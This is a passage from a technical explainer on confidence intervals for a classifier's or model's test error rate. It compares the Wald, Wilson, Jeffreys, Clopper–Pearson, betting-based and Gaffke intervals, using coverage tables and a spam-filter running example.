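Questions within the simulated groups are probably more strongly correlated than those in most real groups. In this model the correlation between two questions on the same passage is 1/(1 + d), where d is a random parameter with mean 1, and the correlation averages about 0.6. Only a Bayesian method built on the same model that generated the data reached nominal coverage at every size. It still did well when Bowyer and colleagues tried different distributions of overall accuracy, but they kept the same distribution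 for d. The evidence against the normal interval seems solid to me, but the evidence for the Bayesian method is weaker.

The central-limit interval failed similarly when two models were compared, whether the models answered the same questions or different ones. Using the t quantile improved coverage, but in small samples the intervals for the difference were more than 1 wide. Measures that aren't averages need extra care. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags, is a ratio of counts, so the central limit theorem applies to it only through a further approximation.

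They recommend the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian interval for small evaluations with right-or-wrong answers. They accept that the normal interval works well with thousands of examples, but choose not to name a sample size at which it becomes reliable, since that depends on the problem. They also argue that there is little reason to look for one, because the alternatives are about as easy to compute and do no worse on large test sets.

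The number of mistakes is a better guide to whether the Wald interval is reliable than "thousands of examples", though the latter is reasonable for a model with a moderate error rate. A model that is wrong on 0.1% of questions makes about three mistakes on 3,000 of them, and the Wald interval's coverage is then about 80%. Bowyer and colleagues note that many models have nearly saturated the large benchmarks, where such low coverage is most likely.

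They also argue that the total size of a benchmark made of different subtasks can't justify a normal approximation, because the subtasks have different distributions. This is right for each subtask's score, where the approximation depends on that subtask's own number of questions, but it seems too strict for the overall average. The central limit theorem extends to independent observations from different distributions, and if the number of questions per subtask is fixed, the usual variance estimate is, if anything, too large.

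### Very high confidence and many models

The central-limit interval is also less reliable at very high confidence levels, which developers need mainly when they compute many intervals at once. Suppose they compute an interval for each of 1,000 models from a test set of 1,000 messages, and want a 95% probability that every interval contains its model's true error. The union bound guarantees this if each interval fails with probability at most 0.00005, or 0.000025 on each side, which corresponds to a normal quantile of 4.06.

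If a model with a true error rate of 0.01 makes two mistakes on 1000 test examples, its Wald upper limit is 0.002 + 4.06 × 0.00141 = 0.0077, which is below the true rate. With three mistakes the limit is 0.01001, just above the true rate. The interval therefore falls entirely below the true rate whenever the model makes two or fewer mistakes. This happens with probability 0.0027, about 100 times the nominal 0.000025.

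If all 1,000 models had this error rate, on average about 2.7 of them would have upper limits that were too low, instead of the intended 0.025. If their mistakes were also independent across models, the chance of at least one such failure would be 93%. The failures would occur among the models with the fewest mistakes on the test set, which are the ones at the top of a leaderboard.

Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap*, studied the same problem for gene-expression data, where researchers run thousands of tests on a handful of samples. Their analysis uses a formula for the far tail of T, the difference between the sample average and the true mean in units of the estimated standard error. To leading order,

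Pr(T < −x) ≈ Φ(−x) · exp(γx³/(3√n)),

where γ is the skewness and Φ the normal distribution function. When the loss is skewed to the right, the exponential factor is the ratio of the true miss probability to the nominal one on the side where the upper limit is too low. It depends on the cube of x, so a skewness that barely matters at 1.96 standard errors can be disastrous at 4.

For the filter with a true error rate of 0.05 and 1,000 messages, the formula gives a factor of 1.4 at the 2.5% level and 18 at the 0.0025% level, while the binomial distribution gives 1.7 and 16. The formula becomes unreliable when mistakes are rarer, and at an error rate of 0.01 it overstates the problem considerably.

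The formula also shows how much data the normal approximation needs. For rare mistakes γ² is roughly 1/R, so keeping the factor below 2 requires

nR ≥ x⁶ / (9 (ln 2)²).

The requirement is about 13 expected mistakes at the 2.5% level, but about 1,000 at the 0.0025% level. A model with an error rate of 0.01 would need 100,000 test messages to reach 1,000 expected mistakes.

Fan and colleagues state that when the data are skewed, the overall error rate of N simultaneous tests remains accurate only if ln N grows more slowly than n^(1/3), whether the tests use the normal or the Student quantile. For 1,000 models (N) and 1,000 messages (n), ln N is 6.9 and n^(1/3) is 10, so ln N is not much smaller than n^(1/3). If the data are bounded, bootstrapping the t statistic weakens the requirement, and ln N only has to grow more slowly than n^(1/2).

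In their simulations, with 600 to 6,000 tests on samples of 6, 20 or 50, they found the normal approximation too inaccurate to be useful. The bootstrap was the most accurate with samples of 20 or 50. With samples of 6 every method was poor, and Student's t was the least bad. The choice of approximation can matter greatly in the far tail. In their example, a t statistic of 6.7 from six observations has a two-sided p-value of 0.1% under the t distribution and 0.000000002% under the normal.

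Intervals with a finite-sample guarantee don't degrade in this way, because the guarantee holds at every confidence level. For the model with two mistakes in 1,000, the Chernoff interval at the same level has an upper limit of 0.0167, which is above the true error rate. In large samples, the Chernoff interval is about 14% wider than the central-limit interval at this level, compared with 39% at the 95% level.

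## Exact and score intervals for an error rate

Under 0–1 loss, the test result is a count of mistakes whose distribution depends on only one unknown, the true error rate R. The developers can compute an interval directly from this distribution, without a normal approximation or a general inequality. For the spam filter, which made 50 mistakes in 1,000 messages, the 95% interval runs from 0.0373 to 0.0654. It has a finite-sample guarantee and is only 4% wider than the Wald interval.

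### The distribution of the number of mistakes

Some messages are harder to classify than others, but before each draw the chance that the next message will fool the filter is always R. The number of mistakes X in n messages therefore has a binomial distribution, as Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, points out:

Pr(X = k) = (n choose k) · R^k · (1 − R)^(n − k).

This formula holds at every n, including n = 1. It needs no assumptions beyond those of the earlier sections.

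A computer can use the formula to sum a tail probability instead of bounding it. If the filter's true error rate were 3%, the probability of 50 or more mistakes in 1,000 messages would be 0.042%. The Chernoff bound on this probability is 0.32%, nearly eight times as large.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, turned these tail probabilities into an interval and printed charts from which readers could take the limits. For x observed mistakes, the lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U solve

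Pr(X ≥ x when R = p_L) = α/2 and Pr(X ≤ x when R = p_U) = α/2.

If the true error rate were below p_L, x or more mistakes would be too unlikely, and if it were above p_U, x or fewer would be too unlikely. If x = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if x = n, the upper limit is 1.

The upper limit is below R only if the observed count is so small that a count no larger than it has probability less than α/2 under R. These counts are 0, 1, …, c for some c, so their total probability is also less than α/2. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses R with probability at most α.

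Solving the two equations doesn't require summing hundreds of terms. Draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number of them at or below p is binomial with success probability p, and it is at least x exactly when the x-th smallest number is at or below p. The x-th smallest of n uniform numbers has the Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution. The limits are therefore quantiles of beta distributions:

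- p_L is the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
- p_U is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

For the filter, these are the 2.5% quantile of Beta(50, 951) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(51, 950), which most statistical software can compute.

### The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but changes the variance. The Wald interval estimates the variance once, at the observed error rate R̂, and uses it for every candidate p. Wilson's test of a candidate p uses the variance that p itself implies, and keeps p if

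|R̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and its two roots are the endpoints:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(n·R̂(1 − R̂) + z²/4).

The Wilson score interval is centered on the error rate that would be observed if the test set had z² more examples (about 3.84 at the 95% level), half of them misclassified.

Wilson's interval does not collapse to a single point when there are no mistakes, because it computes the standard error from each candidate error rate instead of the observed one. With 1,000 messages, a candidate of 0.2% has a standard error of 0.0014, so an observed rate of zero is only 1.4 standard errors away and the candidate stays in the interval. A candidate of 0.5% is 2.2 standard errors away and is excluded. With no mistakes, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 0.0038 for n = 1,000 and z = 1.96.

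The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It treats R as random, with the Jeffreys prior Beta(1/2, 1/2). After x mistakes in n messages, the distribution of R is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), and the interval runs from its α/2 quantile to its 1 − α/2 quantile. The parameters of this distribution are halfway between the two pairs in the Clopper–Pearson formula, so the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval.

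For the filter, the intervals are:

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.0365 | 0.0635 | 0.0270 |
| Wilson | 0.0381 | 0.0653 | 0.0272 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0378 | 0.0648 | 0.0271 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0373 | 0.0654 | 0.0281 |
| Chernoff | 0.0335 | 0.0710 | 0.0375 |

All four alternatives extend farther above 0.05 than below it, which corrects the Wald interval's habit of ending too low.

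### What exactness costs

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated the average width of the Clopper–Pearson interval in large samples. It is approximately

2z√(R(1 − R)/n) + 1/n.

The first term is the central-limit width. The second is the extra width needed to guarantee coverage, and it shrinks faster than the first, so the ratio of the two intervals' widths tends to 1. The Chernoff interval has the same guarantee but stays 39% wider than the central-limit interval however large n becomes.

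The Clopper–Pearson interval is also wider than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals by 1/n, and to that order the difference depends on neither R nor the confidence level. Thulin calculates that reaching an average width of 0.05 takes about 40 more test examples with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys, for any error rate between 5% and 95%. At the width of the filter's interval, the difference is about 73 messages on top of 1,000.

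With 20 test questions, 1/n is 0.05, which is large enough to matter. Bowyer and colleagues, who focus on evaluations of that size, consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. With 1,000 test questions, it's hard to see why anyone would give up the guarantee to narrow the interval by 0.001.

### No mistakes in 1,000 messages

If the filter makes no mistakes, the lower limit is 0 and the developers only need an upper one, so they can spend the whole 5% on that side. The exact limit is the error rate p at which a perfect score has probability (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

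p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

When a predictor makes no errors on n independent test examples, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 messages without a mistake, the upper limit is 0.0030. For a model that solved all 15 competition problems, the exact formula gives a one-sided 95% lower limit on accuracy of 82%, and the two-sided 95% interval has a lower limit of 78%.

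| Method | Upper limit after 1,000 messages without a mistake | Messages without a mistake needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.0030 | 2,995 |
| Chernoff | 0.0030 | 2,995 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0086 | about 8,600 |
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | about 1.5 million |

When the predictor makes no mistakes on the test set, the Chernoff limit equals the exact one. The exponential method bounds the probability of zero mistakes by the expected value of e^(−λX), for any positive λ. As λ grows, the terms with X ≥ 1 vanish and only the probability of X = 0 remains, so the best bound is the exact probability, (1 − p)^n. With one or more mistakes, the Chernoff limit is looser than the exact one.

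Empirical Bernstein's limit also shrinks like 1/n, but its constant is almost three times as large. Hoeffding's limit shrinks only like 1/√n.

The one-sided Wilson and Jeffreys limits are 0.0027 and 0.0019, both below the exact limit and too low for some filters. A filter with a true error rate of 0.2%, for example, makes no mistakes on 13.5% of test sets, and on all of those the Jeffreys limit is below the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*) correct the two-sided Jeffreys interval by using the Clopper–Pearson limit when there are no mistakes.

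### Why coverage jumps up and down

A test set of n messages has only n + 1 possible error counts, so a method without added randomness has only n + 1 possible intervals. The coverage at a true error rate R is the total probability of the error counts whose intervals contain R. These probabilities change smoothly with R, but coverage jumps when R crosses an interval's endpoint, because the whole probability of that error count enters or leaves the total. Coverage also jumps when n changes, because the endpoints move.

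Brown and colleagues give an extreme example for the Wald interval. At a true error rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. When the predictor makes exactly one mistake, the interval's upper endpoint is 0.005006 at n = 591 but 0.004997 at n = 592, so it no longer contains the true rate. The probability of exactly one mistake is 15.3%, which accounts for the drop.

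They also show that the jumps occur even when mistakes are common. At an error rate of 50%, the Wald interval covers 95.1% of the time with 17 examples but only 91.9% with 40. Textbook rules such as "at least 5 expected mistakes" don't prevent these jumps, and checking such a rule requires knowing R.

Every interval for a count has these jumps, including the better ones. Adding up binomial probabilities for 1,000 messages gives the following coverages of the 95% intervals, in percent:

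| True error rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0176% | 16.1 | 83.9 | 98.6 |
| 0.1% | 63.2 | 92.0 | 98.1 |
| 0.5% | 87.1 | 96.2 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 94.2 | 95.0 | 95.8 |

The Wilson interval's coverage varies above and below 95%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval's never falls below it. At an error rate of 5%, the Clopper–Pearson interval lies entirely below the true rate when there are 36 mistakes or fewer, which has probability 2.1%. Including 37 mistakes would raise this to 3.1%, over the limit of 2.5%, and no whole number lies between 36 and 37. The other tail has the same problem, so the probability of a miss is below 2.5% on each side. The shortfall is larger when mistakes are rare. If the expected number of mistakes is below about 3.7, the probability of zero mistakes exceeds 2.5%, so the upper limit is never below the true rate. The interval can then miss only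 by lying entirely above the true rate, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

The first row of the table is the Wilson interval's worst case. With one mistake in 1,000, the lower limit is 0.0177%, so a true error rate slightly below that falls outside the interval whenever the filter makes any mistake. This failure is fairly harmless for a developer worried about releasing a bad filter, because the interval overstates the error rate. The dip in Jeffreys coverage is worse for that developer, because it comes from an upper limit that is too low.

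### The argument over exact intervals

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only when coverage must be at least 95% at every true error rate. They prefer Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 examples or fewer. For larger samples they suggest the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which applies the Wald formula after adding z²/2 mistakes and z²/2 correct answers. Agresti and Coull (1998) also argue against the exact interval in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*. In a companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) report that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are shorter on average than the Wald interval except near 0 and 1, so better coverage often doesn't require a longer interval.

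The disagreement is mostly about what 95% coverage should mean. Supporters of approximate intervals want coverage to average 95% over the possible error rates, and they argue that the worst cases occur at uninteresting error rates near 0 and 1. Thulin replies that people can often be sure a count is binomial, which is rarely true of statistical models, so the usual justification for approximating is weak. He also finds that with 250 examples and error rates between 1% and 99%, the minimum coverage is about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. Even with 2,000 examples, neither Jeffreys nor Wilson has a minimum above 94%.

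Developers hope a classifier's R will be near zero, which favors Clopper–Pearson for a released system's error rate. When models with moderate error rates are compared on a small benchmark, average coverage seems a reasonable criterion, and Wilson is a good choice. Wilson also had the best coverage in the medical-imaging simulations at small sample sizes.

*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) narrows the Clopper–Pearson interval until its average coverage is 95%. Widening a Jeffreys interval until its minimum coverage is 95% works less well. Thulin finds that with 1,000 to 1,500 examples, this requires a nominal level of about 96%. At an error rate of 50% and a width of 0.04, the widened Jeffreys interval needs 186 more examples than Clopper–Pearson.

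Some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper–Pearson's. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval is the shortest, but its 90% interval can extend outside its 95% interval. Blaker's interval always lies within Clopper–Pearson's but sometimes consists of separate pieces.

### What randomization would recover

The excess coverage arises because the number of mistakes takes only whole values, and adding a random number fills the gaps between them. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) describes a method that Stevens proposed in 1950. It draws V uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds it to the number of mistakes, so that the sum has a continuous distribution. Inverting the tails of that distribution gives an interval that misses on each side with probability exactly α/2 at every error rate. This interval always lies strictly inside the Clopper–Pearson interval.

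For the filter, the lower limit would be between 0.0373 and 0.0382 and the upper limit between 0.0643 and 0.0654, depending on V. Both limits rise as V increases, so the width stays near the central-limit width of 0.027. Randomization therefore removes almost exactly the extra width of 1/n in the Clopper–Pearson interval.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, proves that the one-sided version is optimal, meaning that no valid one-sided limit excludes wrong values more often. He applies it to a method that certifies a classifier's answer by running the classifier on many noisy copies of an input, typically 100,000. The gain is greatest when the classifier gives the same answer on nearly every copy, because the ordinary limit then has 100% coverage.

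Few people would accept a randomized interval in a test report. Kabaila lists the standard objections, that two analysts with the same data get different intervals and that the result depends on a number unrelated to the problem. If the filter makes no mistakes on the test set, the one-sided randomized limit solves V(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so it is 0.0023 when V is 0.5. When V is 0.05 or less, no positive p solves the equation and the limit is 0. So one time in twenty, the developers would report that a filter with a perfect score can't make mistakes, the same error that the Wald interval produces.

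Korn's 1987 variant derives the random number from the positions of the mistakes in the sequence of examples, so analysts are sure to agree only if they keep the examples in the same order. Randomization is less of a problem in Voráček's setting, because the certificate already depends on random noise.

### The test set bound in learning theory

Machine learning theorists have long known the exact upper limit, which Langford calls the test set bound. It is the largest error rate at which x or fewer mistakes would have probability at least δ, the permitted failure rate. Langford derives the Chernoff and Hoeffding limits by successively loosening this bound, and considers them useful mainly "when a computer is not handy". For a rain forecaster with 38 mistakes in 100 days, the exact 90% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.47 and Hoeffding's from 0.26 to 0.50.

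Langford recommended that papers report the binomial bound instead of the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation* (Shah and Shanian, 2009) supported this with results from six learning algorithms on 16 datasets. For one classifier with a 7% error rate on 200 examples, the Gaussian interval runs from −0.44 to 0.58, which includes impossible negative error rates, while the binomial bound runs from 0.038 to 0.114.

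But the comparison isn't fair, because Shah and Shanian's Gaussian intervals use the standard deviation of a single loss without dividing it by √n. Langford's printed recipe has the same omission. A correct Wald interval for that classifier runs from 0.035 to 0.105, close to the binomial one.

The evidence that still holds comes from perfect scores. Four of the six algorithms made no mistakes on 4,062 mushroom examples, so their Gaussian intervals are the single point 0, with or without the division, while the binomial upper limit is 0.0009. The recommendation was right, although the two papers make the usual method look much worse than it is. It has had limited influence, and Arawjo notes that guidance for evaluating AI systems still relies on approximations such as the Wald interval.

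Binomial inversion applies only to 0–1 loss. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, explain that the same construction works for any variable whose distribution function is known, but the distribution of a graded loss is almost never known. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, recommends an interval due to Gaffke that extends the method without requiring a known distribution. It equals Clopper–Pearson for 0–1 loss and, by a recent proof, has guaranteed coverage for any bounded loss.

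## Finite-sample intervals that reach the central-limit width

For 0–1 loss, the Clopper–Pearson interval has a guarantee at every sample size, and its width approaches the central-limit width as the test set grows. It works from a count of mistakes, so graded losses require other methods, and several newer ones handle them. The graded loss in the earlier sections has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.08. If it follows a beta distribution, then with 1,000 examples the central-limit interval runs from 0.045 to 0.055 and the empirical Bernstein interval from 0.032 to 0.068. Gaffke's interval, which has the same guarantee as empirical Bernstein, runs from about 0.045 to 0.0565.

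### Betting against a candidate error

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build intervals from a game. Suppose the developers want to know whether the filter's true error could be m. They imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the test losses one at a time. Before seeing the loss Zᵢ, the gambler picks a bet λᵢ between 0 and 1/m. The loss then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λᵢ(Zᵢ − m).

A loss above m earns money and a loss below m costs money. Capping λᵢ at 1/m keeps the wealth from going negative when the loss is 0. The gambler can base λᵢ on earlier losses but must choose it before seeing Zᵢ.

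If m is the true error R, the expected value of the factor is 1 + λᵢ(R − m) = 1 for any bet λᵢ, so no strategy can raise the expected wealth above 1. The wealth is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the final wealth is at least 2/α with probability at most α/2. At the 95% level, this threshold is 40.

A second gambler bets on low losses, multiplying its wealth by 1 + λᵢ(m − Zᵢ) at each step, with λᵢ at most 1/(1 − m). The betting interval contains every m for which both gamblers finish with wealth below 2/α. It misses R only if one of the gamblers reaches 2/α when m = R, which has probability at most α by the union bound.

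For the filter, with m = 0.03 and a fixed bet of λ = 0.7, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.979, and a mistake multiplies it by 1 + 0.7 × 0.97 = 1.679. After 950 correct answers and 50 mistakes, the wealth is about 313, so the interval excludes 3%. With m = 0.035, even the best fixed bet, λ = 0.44, gives a final wealth of only 19, so the interval includes 3.5%.

The Chernoff interval gives the same results. For a loss of 0 or 1, the factor 1 + λ(Z − m) equals e^(sZ)/(1 − m + m·e^s) for a suitable s, so a fixed bet reproduces the Chernoff bound. For a loss strictly between 0 and 1, the betting factor is larger, because it uses the straight line that bounds e^(sZ) from above in the Chernoff derivation, rather than e^(sZ) itself. The wealth from the matching fixed bet is therefore never less than the Chernoff bound implies.

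A test set in which every loss is 0 shows how much the size of the bet matters. The gambler who bets on low losses gains most from the largest allowed bet, λ = 1/(1 − m), which turns each zero loss into a factor of 1 + m/(1 − m) = 1/(1 − m). After n zeros the wealth is (1 − m)^(−n). For a one-sided test the threshold is 1/α, so the gambler rejects every m with (1 − m)ⁿ ≤ α, and the upper limit is

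1 − α^(1/n).

That is the exact binomial limit behind the rule of three. But with this bet, a single loss of 1 reduces the wealth to 0 permanently. A smaller bet leaves some wealth after a mistake but gains less when there are no mistakes. All valid betting methods use the same game and differ only in how they choose λ.

### Why fixed bets stay 39% too wide

For a candidate m near R and a fixed bet λ, the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 gives

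ln(final wealth) ≈ λS − λ²nσ²/2, where S = (Z₁ − m) + … + (Zₙ − m).

The wealth reaches 2/α when S is at least ln(2/α)/λ + λnσ²/2. This threshold is smallest at λ = √(2 ln(2/α)/(nσ²)), where it equals σ√(2n ln(2/α)). So at α = 0.05, the gambler rejects m only when the held-out average is at least √(2 ln(2/α)) = 2.72 standard errors above m.

For a test set of known size, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use this bet with a running estimate of σ² computed from the earlier losses. Their interval needs no separate bound on σ, so it doesn't have to reserve part of α for one, as the empirical Bernstein interval does. This reduces the limiting width from 1.51 to 1.39 times the central-limit width. The remaining factor of 1.39 comes from the exponential method.

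In betting terms, the loss comes from wealth that doesn't contribute to rejection. The test rejects m if the final wealth reaches the threshold 1/δ, which is 40 here. The gambler who finished with 313 had far more than the test needed, and the one who finished with 19 had too little to reject. Since the expected wealth is at most 1 when m is true, both the excess and the shortfall make rejection rarer than it could be. In the ideal case described by Voráček and Orabona, a gambler who always finishes with either 0 or exactly 1/δ rejects a true candidate with probability exactly δ.

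### Bets that aim at the threshold

Voráček and Orabona get closer to this ideal by recalculating the bet before every loss. Their STaR bets (for "sequential target-recalculating") replace the original target with the factor by which the wealth still has to grow, and the original n with the number of losses still to come:

λ = √( 2 ln(threshold/current wealth) / (losses to come × σ²) ).

The gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches the threshold. In one run, an ordinary Bernstein gambler reached the required wealth, kept betting and lost it. Recalculating Hoeffding's bets in this way provably never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it. In simulations with 8 to 256 examples, STaR intervals were shorter than those from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method, and close in length to the specialized binomial intervals for 0–1 losses.

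Their abstract describes the width as optimal up to a factor that tends to 1, but the benchmark is Bernstein's σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) for a one-sided limit, which already contains the inefficient constant. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm without recalculation, and they leave open how much recalculation helps in theory.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, explain why STaR doesn't gain enough to reach the central-limit width. In large samples, the STaR gambler's wealth tracks the probability that the running total of the losses will touch a moving barrier at some point. Some totals touch the barrier early and then drift back below the cutoff of the ordinary test. STaR uses part of its error probability on these cases, whereas the most powerful test for normal data depends only on the final total.

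Their own rule starts from that most powerful test. For a candidate m, the test waits for all n losses and rejects m if the sum S is at least 1.96σ√n. Partway through, if m is true and the losses behave like normal variables, it is possible to calculate the probability p that the test will eventually reject:

p = Φ( (S so far/(σ√n) − 1.96) / √(fraction of losses to come) ).

Before any data, p is 0.025. If the sum is 1.2σ√n after 500 of 1,000 losses, then p = Φ(−0.76/0.707) = 0.14. At the end, p is either 0 or 1. Its expected change is always zero because it is a conditional probability, updated as data arrive. So 40p behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game who starts with 1 and always finishes with 0 or 40, which is the ideal that Voráček and Orabona described.

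The remaining step is to find the bets that make the wealth follow 40p. Differentiating p with respect to the running sum gives

λ = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / ( p · √(losses to come × σ²) ), with p = current wealth/40,

where φ is the normal density. On real losses the gambler uses a running variance estimate in place of σ², never bets more than the game allows, and stops at 0 or 40. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas call this GE-betting, for "Gaussian-efficient". The next table gives the bets at the 95% level as multiples of 1/(σ√k), where k is n for the fixed bet and the number of losses to come for the other two.

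| Current wealth | Fixed bet | STaR | GE-betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.72 | 3.72 | 3.37 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 2.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The GE gambler is the most cautious of the three from the start, and much more cautious near the threshold.

For losses in [0, 1], the theorem guarantees that the interval covers R with probability at least 1 − α at every n. This needs only the conditions of the game, because normality was used only to choose the bets. If the losses are also independent and identically distributed with σ > 0, then √n times the width converges to 2σz with probability 1. The set of surviving candidates is always a single interval because every candidate uses the same running variance estimate, so bisection can find the endpoints.

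The efficiency proof depends on measuring wealth as Φ⁻¹(p). On that scale, each loss changes the wealth by roughly (Zᵢ − m)/√(rσ²), where r is the number of losses still to come, whatever the current wealth. Once adjusted for the time remaining, these changes add up to the usual standardized sum, and the decision agrees with the ordinary normal test. Under the fixed and STaR rules, the size of each change depends on the current wealth, so the outcome still depends on the order of the losses.

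Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas simulated 99% intervals for nine distributions at sample sizes up to a million. At n = 1,000,000, the GE interval was within 0.81% of the central-limit width for every distribution. A randomized version, which multiplies the two thresholds by random numbers between 0 and 1, was within 0.11%. STaR intervals leveled off at a visibly larger width. Averages at the largest sizes come from only 30 simulated test sets per distribution, but differences this consistent are unlikely to be noise.

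### Correcting the normal approximation directly

Austern and Mackey reached the central-limit width in 2022 without betting. When the variance is known, they bound the difference between the tail probability of the standardized average and that of the normal distribution. Unlike the Berry–Esseen bound, which must also hold at the center of the distribution, theirs gets smaller farther into the tail. The margin is the smallest number of standard errors at which the normal tail probability plus this bound is at most α/2. As n grows, the bound shrinks to zero and the margin falls to the normal quantile.

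When the variance is unknown, the method uses part of α to construct a range that contains σ with high probability, then takes the largest margin over that range. As n grows, the range narrows and the share of α it uses can shrink, so the interval's width still converges to the central-limit width. As with Hoeffding's interval for identically distributed losses, the losses must be independent and have a known range. At moderate n the interval can be wide, because the range for σ is wide and the margin must cover the worst value in it.

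### Gaffke's interval

The narrowest deterministic interval in most published comparisons is older than any of these. It uses a statistic that Gaffke proposed in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean*. Gaffke conjectured in 2005 that the resulting test was valid, but nobody could prove it in general for two decades.

The construction averages the losses with random weights. Cut a stick of length 1 at n uniformly random points, which produces n + 1 pieces with lengths D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ. (Their joint distribution is the uniform Dirichlet distribution.) Keep the observed losses fixed and let only the weights vary. Then

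- the lower limit is the α/2 quantile of D₁Z₁ + … + DₙZₙ
- the upper limit is the 1 − α/2 quantile of D₀ + D₁Z₁ + … + DₙZₙ.

The piece D₀ belongs to an imaginary extra example, which has the worst possible loss, 1, for the upper limit and the best possible loss, 0, for the lower limit. For the filter, the upper limit puts random weights on 51 losses of 1 and 950 losses of 0. The total weight on the ones follows the Beta(51, 950) distribution, which also gives the Clopper–Pearson limit.

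The underlying test takes nonnegative variables X₁, …, Xₙ and tests the hypothesis that their means are at most 1. It computes K, the probability over the random weights that D₁X₁ + … + DₙXₙ is at most 1, and rejects if K ≤ α. Setting Xᵢ = Zᵢ/m tests whether the error rate is at most m, and setting Xᵢ = (1 − Zᵢ)/(1 − m) tests whether it is at least m. In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* that, when the hypothesis is true, Pr(K ≤ α) ≤ α for every n and every α. The variables must be independent but need not be identically distributed. The proof also settled the coverage of an interval that Learned-Miller and Thomas had proposed separately, because the two intervals turned out to be the same.

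With the losses fixed, the randomly weighted average has a mean close to R̂ and a variance close to s²/n, and it is approximately normal when n is large, so its quantiles approach the endpoints of the central-limit interval. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, prove this convergence. They also prove that the interval remains as narrow as possible, to leading order, when α shrinks as the test set grows, either exponentially or more slowly. They know of no other interval with all three properties. The result for small α matters when developers compare many models at once.

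The imaginary example causes most of the remaining extra width. Its average weight is 1/(n + 1), so it raises the upper limit by about (1 − R̂)/n and lowers the lower limit by about R̂/n. This adds about 1/n to the width, the same amount that Thulin found for the Clopper–Pearson interval. The next table compares the mean widths of 95% intervals that Ming and colleagues measured with the central-limit width 2σz/√n.

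| Loss distribution | σ | Central-limit, n = 100 | Gaffke | Austern–Mackey | Central-limit, n = 1,000 | Gaffke | Austern–Mackey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1, error rate 50% | 0.50 | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.251 | 0.0620 | 0.0629 | 0.0741 |
| 0–1, error rate 10% | 0.30 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.223 | 0.0372 | 0.0382 | 0.0704 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.29 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.251 | 0.0358 | 0.0367 | 0.0664 |
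| Beta(2, 5) | 0.16 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.233 | 0.0198 | 0.0209 | 0.0477 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.08 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.211 | 0.0097 | 0.0109 | 0.0371 |

At n = 1,000, Gaffke's interval is about 0.001 wider than the central-limit interval for every distribution, as the calculation predicts. The Austern–Mackey interval is 1.2 to 3.8 times as wide as the central-limit interval, even though the two methods have the same limit.

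The Austern–Mackey figures are somewhat too high because Ming and colleagues, to save computing time, searched for the worst σ on a grid of only 11 points. In direct checks, the grid overstated the interval's half-width by about 0.01 at n = 100 and 0.009 at n = 500. Gaffke's interval would still be narrower for all five distributions at n = 100 if 0.02 were subtracted from each Austern–Mackey width. At n = 1,000 the error is large compared with some of the differences in width, but it probably doesn't explain a width of 0.037 against 0.011.

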